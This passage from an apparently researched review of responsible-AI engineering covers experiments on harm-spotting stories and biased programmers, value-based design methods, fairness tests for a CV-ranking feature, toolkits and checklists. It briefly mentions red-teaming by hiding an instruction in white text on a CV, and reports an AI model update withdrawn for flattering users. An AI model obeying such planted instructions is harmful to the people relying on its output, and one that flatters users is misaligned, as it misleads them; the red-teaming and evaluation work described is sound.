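| New categories of harm found in the second part | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The sticky-story group spent twice as long on the second part and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. One participant who worked on code generation had dismissed responsible AI at the start and found no harms without a story. After reading the sticky stories, the participant accepted that a model could favour code written by English speakers. The five participants who were already committed to responsible AI behaved much the same with either kind of story.

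This is fairly good evidence for the third rung of the ladder, helping people notice problems. The comparison between the two kinds of story is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The comparison with no story is weaker because the task without a story always came first, and participants may have improved with practice. A researcher was also present, asking participants to think aloud, and an engineer working alone to a deadline might skim. A longer list of harms is also not always better. Sticky stories were slightly less likely than ordinary stories to be relevant to the system (89% against 98%), and a team that worries about an implausible disaster has less time for a common one.

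Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, adding safety filters or tightening the checks on data labels. The three from the other group reported little or nothing. This is weak evidence of an effect on products, because people who had made changes were probably more likely to answer and the researchers did not inspect the products.

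### Data, reminders, advice and incentives

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the fourth rung because it examined working models instead of answers or lists. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a program to predict a person's mathematical ability from the kind of details found on a job application. They then applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real test results the researchers already had from an international survey of adult skills, producing 8.2 million predictions to check.

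The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The control group received skewed training data, in which people who fitted the stereotype of who is good at mathematics were over-represented. A company might end up with similar data if it used whatever records it had to hand.
- A second group received representative data.
- A third group received the skewed data with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
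- The last group received the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group. Most participants were doing the task as graded homework, and some had to reach a higher accuracy to pass or could earn more extra credit. To detect unequal treatment directly, they included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

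Skewed data caused most of the bias. Representative data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from a change in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more. Better tools and better incentives were each more effective in combination, which matters for the dispute between people who favour one or the other.

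The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. A biased model might score every woman ten points too low, while a high-variance model might score some women ten points too high and others ten points too low, so its errors roughly cancel out across the group. A manager who saw accuracy rise after a reminder could easily conclude that the fairness problem was solved, even though the model still underrated women as a group.

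The technical advice had mixed results. Engineers who understood it reduced the bias in their models. Most did not understand it, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the plan for the trial, they suspected that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply such advice. The engineers who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with, so the result does not prove that better teaching would have helped the others. It suggests that a company should build the correction into its data tools where it can, rather than rely on each engineer to read a paper and apply it.

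Cowgill and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that biased software reflects the prejudices of the people who write it. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs, because two men's programs tended to make the same errors.

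For a company, the main limitation is how the researchers scored the programs. They judged every program on a representative population with known test results, so engineers who corrected the bias against women also scored better. The CV team might not have such data. If it trains and tests the model on past hiring decisions, the model that best reproduces those decisions, including their prejudice, will look the most accurate. Stronger rewards for accuracy could then make the model less fair.

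The participants were also less experienced than most commercial teams. About four fifths were on a university training course, and half of those had worked for eight months or less, although 31% had been software engineers at a household-name company. The registered plan called for 200 freelance developers, but only 60 took part. (Cowgill and colleagues describe the 60 as 20% of the total, but 60 out of about 400 is about 15%.) Everyone worked alone, and nobody had to persuade a manager to delay a release.

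Managers can respond to warnings about bias differently from engineers. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked participants to act as managers deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon the AI and have people review the applications instead, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities and engineers could improve it further. Arguments that compared the AI with the existing human process had the opposite effect.

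At the CV company, a general warning might therefore lead management to cancel a feature that is fairer than the recruiters it would assist. A report comparing the model's shortlisting rates with the recruiters' would be more useful. Cancelling the feature might still be right, but management would be deciding with evidence about both options.

### A trial that follows products to release

None of these experiments followed a product into use. A better trial might start from what Berman and colleagues call a theory of change, a written account of how each step in a practice should lead to the next. For the CV feature, the steps might be that the data scientist runs the fairness test, the test finds a gap, the team has time to retrain the model, and fewer good applicants miss out on an interview. Researchers who measured each step could see where the practice failed. Perhaps nobody runs the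 test, or the head of product overrides the result.

The trial should assign whole teams to each condition, because engineers on the same team share code and talk to one another. It should also include several companies, since a checklist may work only where managers already take ethics seriously. Four groups would allow it to test tools and authority at the same time:

| | No new approval | A senior manager must approve the fairness of each release |
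|---|---|---|
| **No new tool** | Ordinary practice | Approval alone |
| **Automated fairness test** | Test alone | Test and approval |

If the test alone improved products, that would be strong evidence for relying on better tools. The sceptics would be right that authority decides the outcome if the test helped only when combined with approval. The Cowgill trial gives a reason to study the two together, because better data and stronger incentives reinforced each other there.

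Outside auditors who do not know which group a team belongs to could then examine every product. For CV-ranking features, they could use a collection of CVs with known qualifications, including pairs that differ only in the applicant's gender. The collection has to be private so that teams can't tune their models to it. The auditors should also record accuracy, cost and delay, so that a company can weigh them against any gain in fairness.

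The count must include every feature that teams had planned at the start, not only those they released. If the fairness test leads teams with the worst models to cancel their features, that could be the trial's most valuable effect, but researchers who looked only at released features would miss it.

This kind of audit would provide evidence for the fourth rung. The fifth rung requires data on real applicants, because a recruiter can ignore or misuse a fair ranking. Researchers would have to track who was interviewed and, where possible, how those people performed in the job. Berman and colleagues also recommend that people affected by such systems help decide what counts as effective. Rejected applicants might care about getting an explanation or a chance to appeal, which comparing shortlisting rates would not measure.

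The biggest practical obstacle is the number of teams needed. Suppose half of all CV features would meet the four-fifths ratio without the fairness test, and 70% would meet it with the test. By the same convention as before, researchers would need about 90 teams with the test and 90 without it to detect that improvement reliably. If the test raised the share to only 60%, they would need about 385 of each. Researchers could use the same teams to test the effect of approval, since half of each group would have it. But to find out whether the test works better with approval, they would need roughly four times as many teams, assuming an effect of similar size. Few companies have that many teams building comparable products. Researchers could reduce the number somewhat by measuring the size of each gap instead of recording a pass or a fail.

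Smaller trials could still measure behaviour instead of opinion. Ferman and Finamor (2025) placed an experiment inside a real recruitment exercise for research posts at an international economic organisation. Candidates who made a simple coding error were 20% more likely to detect it when it led to an unexpected result. An engineer who expects men to outscore women might similarly fail to look for a bug that produces that result. A company could put a skewed data set into a routine exercise and see which practices lead engineers to notice the skew.

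Companies that may object to withholding a useful safeguard from a control group could test it while introducing it in stages, as they often do with new procedures. If they chose the order by lottery, the later teams would serve as a comparison until their turn came. Large experiments are also possible inside a working company, as research on discrimination shows. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one firm. The researchers found no evidence that making managers more accountable narrowed the gap between white and minority employees, and they thought it unlikely that this was because the sample was too small. A null result from an experiment that large could justify a company's decision to stop relying on a practice, but the experiment with the ACM's code was too small to do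 so.

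## How is a principle turned into a requirement, a task or a test?

Before researchers can test whether a practice changes a product, someone has to turn the principle behind it into work that an engineer can plan, finish and check. Sanderson and colleagues found at CSIRO that teams often skip this step. In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) drew on what appear to be the same interviews and found that teams that did assess ethical risks tended to do so only once, even if the system kept learning from new data.

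### From people's values to system requirements

The oldest of the methods for closing this gap is value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman began developing in the 1990s. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, they work out who has a stake in the system, including people who will never use it, and which values are at issue. In the empirical part, they interview or observe those people. In the technical part, they examine how particular features support or hinder those values.

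For the CV feature, the conceptual work would identify rejected applicants as stakeholders. Interviews might show that they mind getting no explanation more than being ranked by software. The technical work could then compare a model that gives reasons for its scores with one that does not.

*Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) mentions a later addition, "value dams and flows", for handling conflicts between values. Designers first rule out any feature that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose (a dam), then prefer those that many stakeholders welcome (a flow). For example, if a few disabled applicants strongly objected to a model that marks people down for gaps in employment, the team would remove that penalty, even if most applicants did not care.

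Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit value sensitive design with more than 200 case studies. Their complaint is that it has no fixed process for a company to follow. The IEEE 7000 standard, which took five years to develop, is meant to supply one. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote it, so the article is a well-informed account by an advocate. The process runs roughly as follows:

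1. The organisation commits time, money and senior support. It appoints a "Value Lead", who guides the work but does not take over responsibility for ethics from everyone else.
2. The team asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy. What benefits and harms would follow if many people used the system? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which principles that team members want to preserve in society does it affect?
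3. The team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the specific qualities that make up each value, such as informed consent. It adds qualities that the stakeholders missed but that appear in law or philosophy.
4. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. The seven criteria include whether the organisation uses people merely as a means and whether it has considered existing ethical guidelines.
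5. The team writes "ethical value requirements" for each quality. Some are technical, and others concern the organisation, such as hiring enough staff to answer requests for help.
6. The team considers what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is.

The team records every link in a numbered "Value Register", so an engineer who wonders why a control exists can trace it back to something a stakeholder said. For the CV feature, one chain might look like this (the details are invented):

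| Link | Entry for the CV feature |
|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness |
| Value quality | No penalty for time spent caring for a relative |
| Ethical value requirement | Adding a two-year career break to a CV changes its score by no more than 2 points out of 100 |
| Threat | The model has learned from recruiters who rejected people with career breaks |
| Control | Remove the length of gaps from the model's inputs, and compare scores for pairs of CVs with and without a break |

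Spiekermann and Winkler advise teams not to start from a published list of principles. In their example, two groups of students analysed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. The group that had read such a list identified privacy as the main ethical issue. The other group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, and it identified helpfulness, such as finding an assistant quickly. The advice may be sound, but only the second group visited the shop, and that alone could explain the difference. Privacy would also come up again at the ranking stage, because the law protects it.

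Most of the evidence for the method comes from its developers. In three case studies, stakeholders identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a telemedicine start-up, students listed 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 ways it could promote them. Spiekermann and Winkler say the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These results concern noticing problems, the third rung of the evidence ladder, and a long list may contain many trivial items.

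The method may have had a larger effect at UNICEF's Yoma platform, whose chief technology officer said it brought an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, though this was one person's estimate in an interview. At the telemedicine company, managers had already settled the business purpose and were less willing to change it. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) presents this company as one of four case studies that tested the method.

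The process also requires a lot from suppliers, who must give the company access to their systems. The CV company would find it difficult to get this access if it had built its scoring model on another firm's language model. It might have to change supplier or build the component itself, and few managers would agree to either for one feature.

### Questions and stories for each sprint

Researchers in Finland, several of them at the University of Jyväskylä, looked for a lightweight method that would fit into a sprint. They began with RESOLVEDD, which has nine steps and comes from a business ethics textbook. The user reviews the facts, estimates what the ethical problem is, lists possible solutions and predicts their outcomes. The user then considers each solution's likely impact on people, examines which values it upholds or violates, evaluates the options, decides, and defends the decision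 against objections.

In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) required five student teams on a ten-week course to use RESOLVEDD. Each team designed a futuristic product, and the researchers interviewed the teams afterwards. The students disliked the method. One team called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something, and another complained that it "didn't give us any answers to anything". Some found it more useful to talk about ethical issues freely, and then fitted their conclusions into the nine steps because the course required it.

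The exercise still led the teams to record their decisions and reasons, and their discussions made them think about their own responsibility. One team worried about misuse of its vehicle and decided to register owners biometrically so that nobody else could drive it. But the teams could not agree on who would be accountable if a product caused harm, and some left that to the user.

Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that a compulsory tool can prompt ethical reflection even among people who resent it, but that the commitment disappears once the tool is optional. The first conclusion is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, so an hour of unstructured discussion might have worked just as well. The researchers inferred the second from the students' lack of interest in continuing to use the tool, and did not follow them into later projects.

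The group then designed its own method, ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards under eight themes, such as data, fairness and transparency (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020). Each card explains why an issue matters, gives a practical example and has space for notes. It also lists questions for the team, without supplying correct answers. The questions on the communication card include whether users know they are dealing with an AI system and how the team uses their feedback.

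According to *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021), a team selects the relevant cards for each sprint and records why it chose them. During the sprint, it reviews the cards and notes how it acted on each one. In the sprint when the CV team builds the recruiter's screen, it might choose the communication card and decide that the screen must state that software produced the ranking. The product manager can then add that requirement to the backlog.

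The researchers tried the first three versions of the method on 27 student teams who were developing ideas for autonomous shipping. The students' notes showed that some had changed their ideas after analysing the ethics. The teams also found the method cumbersome and ignored the prescribed order, using whichever cards seemed useful, so the researchers dropped the fixed process. Two developers later used an adapted deck in a real blockchain project, with about six cards per sprint, and eight researchers tried another version at a conference.

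This is modest evidence that the cards help people notice problems. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) observed that nobody had analysed ECCOLA beyond its development and validation. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed benchmark for whether a system is ethical enough, so they aimed to raise awareness rather than prove an effect on products.

A good discussion is of little use to engineers unless someone turns its conclusions into work. Agile teams often describe work as user stories in the form "As a [type of user], I want [something], so that [reason]". Each story has acceptance criteria, the conditions it must meet to count as finished. *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) proposes ethical user stories, which also cite the principle or ECCOLA card that prompted them.

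One example comes from Smart Harbor, an industrial project on managing the flow of passengers through a port. A passenger wants the system not to store data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The acceptance criteria require the system to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to anonymise or destroy identifying data within the legal time limit. An engineer can test the time limit by creating a fictional passenger, moving the system's clock forward and checking that the identifying data has gone. She cannot test compliance with the GDPR in the same way, so a lawyer would have to break it down further.

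Halme and colleagues studied 689 user stories, 435 from students and 254 from the port project. In one exercise, students took 18 minutes on average to write a story, and ethical stories seemed to take no longer than others. This counters the common objection that ethics takes extra time, but only for writing stories, which is usually the quickest part of the work.

At the port, 51 people from industry and universities attended three workshops and produced 367 notes. Eight university researchers working as developers on the project then turned the notes into stories. The study therefore shows that industrial partners can supply the concerns, but it does not show that ordinary developers would turn them into stories without help.

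Course staff found that student teams had implemented some ethical user stories in their products. Halme and colleagues leave open how company teams prioritise such stories and whether they build them. A product manager under pressure can leave an ethical story at the bottom of the backlog indefinitely.

### A catalogue of patterns

Software engineers often write up a reusable solution as a pattern, which describes a recurring problem, the situation in which it arises and a way to solve it. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) applied this format to responsible AI in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, drawing on 205 academic sources and 69 others, such as material from companies and governments. The catalogue contains governance patterns for regulators, managers and teams, process patterns for the steps of development, and product patterns, which are features to build into the system. *Developing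 Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) put the total at 63, with 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products.

Lu and colleagues wanted the catalogue to address the narrowness of technical fixes as well as the vagueness of principles. Those fixes concentrated on values that are easy to express mathematically, such as privacy and fairness, and on the model rather than the whole system. A perfectly fair score in the CV feature could still do harm if the recruiter's screen hid everyone below the top tenth. A product pattern can address that part of the system, for example with a switch that makes the software suggest rather than decide.

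CSIRO's *RAI User Story* is one of the process patterns. In condensed form, it reads:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| For whom | Product managers, business analysts and people who use the AI |
| Stage | Requirements |
| Context | Ethics matters from the start, but principles are abstract, and teams often overlook the requirements or mention them only briefly |
| Problem | How can a team find out what its responsible AI requirements are? |
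| Solution | Discuss a set of question cards, write the answers as user stories, add them to the backlog and assign them to sprints by priority |
| Benefits | The team can trace each requirement, considers ethics early and becomes more aware of it |
| Drawbacks | The stories are hard to scale to large projects, reflect their writers' biases and may miss some concerns |
| Related patterns | Verifiable requirements (give each story acceptance criteria) and acceptance testing (the customer writes the tests before the team builds the feature) |
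| Known uses | ECCOLA, a similar deck of 25 cards, and a study of human values in requirements work |

The drawbacks field is valuable because a busy team can see what a practice will probably fail to do before adopting it. The known uses are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that somebody has proposed or tried the solution, and most of them here are methods that researchers developed. The pattern also imposes no consequence on a team that releases the product with its ethical stories unfinished, but an automated test can.

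### Fairness as a test

An automated fairness test runs the model on CVs for which the team already knows the right answers, calculates a fairness metric and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the test set for the CV feature contains 300 applicants from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 30 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 70 | 21 |
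| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 7 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 80/200 = 40% | 28/100 = 28% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 70/100 = 70% | 21/30 = 70% |
| Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 10/100 = 10% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 70/80 = 87.5% | 21/28 = 75% |

A test of the four-fifths ratio takes only a few lines of code:

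```
rate_a = 80 / 200      # 0.40
rate_b = 28 / 100      # 0.28
assert min(rate_a, rate_b) / max(rate_a, rate_b) >= 0.8
```

The ratio is 0.70, so the test fails and GitHub can block the change. An engineer could write an equally short test for equal opportunity, the standard under which qualified people have the same chance in each group. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, gives the formula:

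TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) = TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

TP is the number of true positives (qualified people on the shortlist) and FN is the number of false negatives (qualified people left off it). Both sides equal 0.70, so the same model passes. It also passes a stricter test called equalised odds, because unqualified people in each group have the same 10% chance of being shortlisted. But it fails predictive parity, which requires shortlisted people in each group to be equally likely to be qualified.

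Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, *t* the chance that a qualified person reaches the shortlist and *f* the chance that an unqualified person does, then

selection rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*.

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). Here that is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the 12 points between 40% and 28%. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the model is as likely to select an unqualified person as a qualified one, which would make it useless.

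The team could pass the four-fifths test through changes that affect applicants differently. It could shortlist four more people from group B, raising that group's rate to 32%, which is exactly four fifths of group A's 40%. If all four are qualified, 83% of qualified applicants in group B would reach the shortlist, compared with 70% in group A. If all four are unqualified, the model would pass both the four-fifths and equal opportunity tests, but the change would probably waste four people's time at interviews and achieve little else. The team could also pass the four-fifths test by removing ten people in group A from the shortlist, which would help nobody in group B.

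Choosing the test is therefore an ethical decision. It depends partly on why fewer people in group B count as qualified. If the job legally requires a nursing licence, there is a good case for giving licensed applicants equal chances. If "qualified" means having a degree that the work doesn't need, equal opportunity would preserve an unfair barrier that the selection ratio would at least reveal. The four-fifths threshold does not settle the matter either, since it comes from 1978 American guidelines on employee selection, which used it as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination.

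The person accountable for the product should choose the metric, with legal advice and the views of applicants, before anyone sees the results. An engineer who has to choose under time pressure will probably pick one that the product passes.

Group B also has only 30 qualified applicants, so the margin of error on its 70% rate is about 16 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be 55% or 85%, so even a model with equal rates on this test may treat the groups differently. The team needs more CVs from group B before it relies on the result.

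A paired test avoids the argument over who is qualified, because the engineer changes only the name on a CV and checks whether the score changes. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) found such a check in an open-source project's instructions for coding agents. Mim describes Themis, a program that generates tests for discrimination in software. A paired test on names will miss a model that treats names equally but lowers scores for career breaks, so the group comparisons are still needed.

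### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

Engineers rarely need to write these formulas themselves, because free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 include them. Mim reports that AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 fairness metrics. Mim also found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 public fairness projects. If a team's release process depends on one of the other 42, bugs in that project may go unfixed.

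Research on fairness work in industry usually starts from a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and others, conducted when testing mostly followed outside complaints. In 2024, Oldfield and others surveyed practitioners and found that a larger share considered fairness important than in Holstein's study, although the two samples differed. Deng and colleagues, who reviewed both studies, report that practitioners now often use the toolkits to audit products.

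Some practitioners use fairness toolkits badly. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants who regarded sex as a sensitive characteristic tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring the data on sex. This seldom works, because a model can infer sex from other details on a CV, such as membership of a women's football club. It can also make matters worse, because a team without that data can't compare results for men and women.

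In 2023, Balayn and others found that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the metrics they had picked to justify the model. In the CV example, a team could accurately report that its model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but leave out that it fails predictive parity and the four-fifths ratio. The simplest safeguard is to record the metric and threshold before running the test, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance.

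The review's lead authors also wrote these two studies, but later work by others supports them. Deng and colleagues cite research up to 2025 in which practitioners still misread or placed too much trust in the results of fairness and explanation tools. Engineers also often lack training in how to explain the results to managers, who usually decide whether to delay a release.

The toolkits are partly at fault. Most of them evaluate a model's predictions but give little help with earlier choices, such as which data to collect or what the model should predict. They also rely on the team knowing who belongs to which group, though companies often face restrictions on collecting such data. Researchers have proposed that toolkits include an explanation of the assumptions behind each metric and guidance on when it is appropriate. This would help the engineer who deletes the sex column, but probably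 not the manager who wants a passing score.

### Tests for open-ended outputs

All the metrics so far assume that the system makes a simple decision, such as whether to shortlist someone. Suppose the company replaces its score with a paragraph that a language model writes about each applicant. The model might call a man "assertive" and a woman with the same experience "abrasive", or invent a qualification. None of the formulas applies directly, because there is no fixed set of outputs to count.

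Deng and colleagues report that practitioners interviewed since 2023 have found it hard to define a fair output. Generative models can produce a vast range of outputs, and it is often unclear which groups an output affects. People who build chatbots also worry about invented facts, emotional manipulation and inappropriate tone. Standard fairness libraries mostly lack tests for these problems, and practitioners want tools that evaluate whole conversations.

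The usual substitute is an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of inputs with rules for judging the outputs. The CV company could assemble 1,000 CVs, many of them in pairs that differ only in name, and define failures such as an invented fact or a harsher description of the same experience. People or another language model would grade the paragraphs. People should check a sample of any grades given by a language model, because it may miss the same kinds of error that the model it grades makes. The suite becomes a release criterion when the company decides in advance how many failures of each kind will stop the release.

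A model that passes all 1,000 cases in such a suite could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a service that writes 200,000 paragraphs a month could produce 600 bad ones. Even this calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real CVs and that the graders catch every failure.

In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave in ways that an ordinary test suite would miss, for example by hiding an instruction to the model in white text on a CV. The company can set a release criterion here too, such as having no unresolved serious findings after two weeks of attempts. It cannot use the results to estimate how often the system fails in normal use, because the testers choose unusual inputs on purpose. The findings also depend heavily on who the testers are, since someone who has been out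 of work for years may think of problems that a security engineer would not.

Some companies now involve users in red-teaming, but Deng and colleagues report that practitioners are often unsure which procedures, approvals and safeguards they need. Managers may hesitate to show unfinished features to outsiders, and users usually join after the main features are complete. By then, it is easier for the team to add a filter for harsh adjectives than to reconsider whether a language model should describe applicants.

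A product can pass its release tests and still fail if none of them covers the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that its pre-release evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It gave the testers' impressions less weight than the other results and released the update.

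Teams can partly make up for this by learning from the failures users report. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly record these failures in internal databases. If the CV company adds every confirmed complaint to its evaluation suite, it can at least check that the next version doesn't repeat known mistakes. But applicants can only complain about their own paragraph if they see it, so the company would also have to show it to them.

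### Does a formal test distort the value?

Some critics think problems begin as soon as a team turns fairness into a number. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four co-authors made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. They argued that abstraction, which makes modular design possible by ignoring detail, misleads engineers about fairness because fairness is a property of a whole social setting and not of a component.

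They described several traps, most of which could affect the CV feature. The team might test the ranking but ignore the recruiter, who can pass over every woman on a balanced shortlist. It might reuse a threshold from American hiring in a country with different laws and different disadvantaged groups. A formula cannot capture whether applicants had a fair hearing or a chance to appeal. The ranking might change how people behave, for instance by leading applicants to fill their CVs with words that raise their ranking. The team might never consider that the employer could do better without the software.

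These are serious objections to treating a passed test as proof of fairness, but they are less convincing as a case against testing. The team already trains the scoring model to meet a formal goal, usually to reproduce past hiring decisions as accurately as possible. If the team refuses to express fairness as a number, it will judge the model on accuracy alone, and the model may favour one group without anybody noticing. A written threshold is also easier to challenge than a principle like "treat all people fairly", because a colleague who thinks 0.8 is too low can say so in the pull request.

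The main disagreement is about what teams do after a test passes. Critics fear that teams will stop discussing the ethical issue once they have a number. Balayn's study supports this fear, since some practitioners in it picked metrics to justify a model. A team can reduce that risk by keeping each test linked to the reason for it, as the Value Register does, and by writing down what the test leaves out.

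The company could also widen the test to cover the recruiter's choices by asking employers which shortlisted applicants they interviewed and comparing interview rates between groups. It would still need to ask rejected applicants whether they had a fair hearing, because that cannot be determined from the shortlisting data.

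## Do checklists, datasheets and model cards change what teams do?

Checklists give a team points to go through at set moments, so that it does not forget steps such as running a fairness test. Datasheets record what a team knew about its data, and model cards record what it knew about its model, so that results are easier to question later. All three require few resources, but a team can complete any of them without much thought.

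### Two checklists

Deon, a free checklist from the data science firm DrivenData, is among the simplest of these tools. An engineer runs one command to create a file called ETHICS.md, to keep with the project's code. The default list in DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* has 21 questions, covering data collection through deployment. For example, teams check whether they have tested the model's results for fairness across groups, whether they have considered the effects of optimising for their chosen metrics, and whether they can switch the model off or return to an earlier version.

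A tick is better evidence of careful work on some of these questions than on others. An engineer can prove that the off switch works by using it, but she can honestly tick the question about metrics after a minute's thought. DrivenData accepts this, since it wrote the questions to start discussions among people acting in good faith and encourages teams to delete questions or mark them as not applicable. Anyone who proposes a new question for the default list must cite a published case in which neglecting the issue caused real harm.

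Deon has only some of the five parts of an actionable rule. DrivenData recommends adding the file at the start of a project, which is a trigger of sorts, but the checklist has no owner and no consequence. A project can display a Deon badge, which shows only that somebody added the badge. The CV company could supply the missing parts by requiring a named person to confirm that the team has completed the items and having GitHub block the release without that sign-off, though GitHub still could not detect whether anyone had discussed the items.

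*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer list, developed with the people who would use it. The *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages of a product's life and suggests pause points for each. A pause point, a term from surgery, is a moment when work stops anyway and people have time to go through a list. The last column below applies some of the items to the CV feature.

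| Stage | A suggested pause point | One item, in short | What the CV team might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meeting to approve the product idea | Consider whether the system should exist, and whether it should use AI | Compare the ranking with a simple filter for required licences |
| Define | Design review | Define fairness criteria and how far the system may deviate from them | Choose a metric and threshold before training |
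| Prototype | Go/no-go discussion | Test with varied users even if the system meets its criteria | Watch recruiters use the ranked list |
| Build | Review before shipping | If the system fails its criteria, revise it or document why that is impossible | Retrain the model, or record why a gap remains |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Decide how to choose when to roll back or shut down | Agree what size of gap would lead the company to withdraw the ranking |
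| Evolve | Regular product review | Monitor the fairness criteria after release | Compare shortlisting rates every month |

At most stages of the checklist, the team defines something, looks for harms that could follow from it and revises it. If a harm remains, the team documents why and should "consider aborting development". A team that considers stopping but carries on has therefore complied. The checklist also has no sign-off, although one item requires the team to report potential harms from sensitive uses to senior management.

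### What practitioners hoped for and feared

In the 2020 study, 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies took part in interviews or workshops. They included 15 product or programme managers, 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers and five software engineers. The researchers first held 14 interviews while drafting an initial checklist with colleagues. In two rounds of 90-minute workshops, participants then marked the items they wanted to change and those that would be easy or difficult for their teams. In the second round, they also responded to storyboards showing how a checklist might be used, for example by a product manager adapting it for a team.

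Participants mainly wanted the checklist to make raising concerns less personal. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", because the process had no point at which anybody was supposed to speak up. Another said that teams short of time first drop whatever is not part of an official process. An official list would give a junior designer a reason, unrelated to her personality, to raise fairness. Madaio and colleagues point to surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists.

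Participants also expected problems. One recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their software was secure. Others feared that numerical targets would be easy to game, so the checklist leaves each team to set its own thresholds. Most participants thought it would be hard to get the views of people affected by a system. Product teams also said that after release they monitored revenue and speed but not fairness, even when they had tested for fairness beforehand.

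One participant said accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use a product, had become a serious requirement at their company. Teams once would not delay a release over an accessibility problem, but now they do. The participant credited a checklist with making the requirements clear, though the company's leaders had presumably also decided to accept the delays.

The study shows what practitioners expected from a checklist before they had used it. The researchers did not test whether teams with the checklist noticed more problems or built different products. They planned pilot studies with teams as the next step.

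### The work of fitting a checklist to a team

A team that adopts a general checklist still has a good deal of work to do adapting it. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 13 practitioners from seven organisations thought aloud while adapting the same fairness checklist to their own projects. Six had used a checklist at work before, including three who had used this one.

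Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant loved the item on who the system gives power to and takes power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the CV feature, a product manager might decide that recruiters gain power over applicants, and then add an appeal button to the backlog. The checklist doesn't explain how to get from such a finding to a task, and participants often doubted that anyone on their team had the time or knowledge to do it.

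One participant wanted to add the fairness items to an existing privacy review to avoid "review fatigue". This would save time, but Madaio and colleagues warn that a team may then treat fairness as a form of privacy. A privacy reviewer might praise the CV team for not collecting applicants' sex, even though the team needs that data for its fairness test. Project-management software can also be a poor fit, because a task usually counts as finished once somebody closes it, but the team has to return to fairness whenever it changes the model.

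Adapting the checklist can itself be useful. One participant's team discussed at the start of a project whether its model should include race or gender. When the question came up again, they could refer back to that conversation instead of repeating it. Another participant thought that professionals became more aware of the issues after going through such a list a few times. These reports suggest that the discussion helps people notice problems, but they are participants' own impressions from one-hour interviews.

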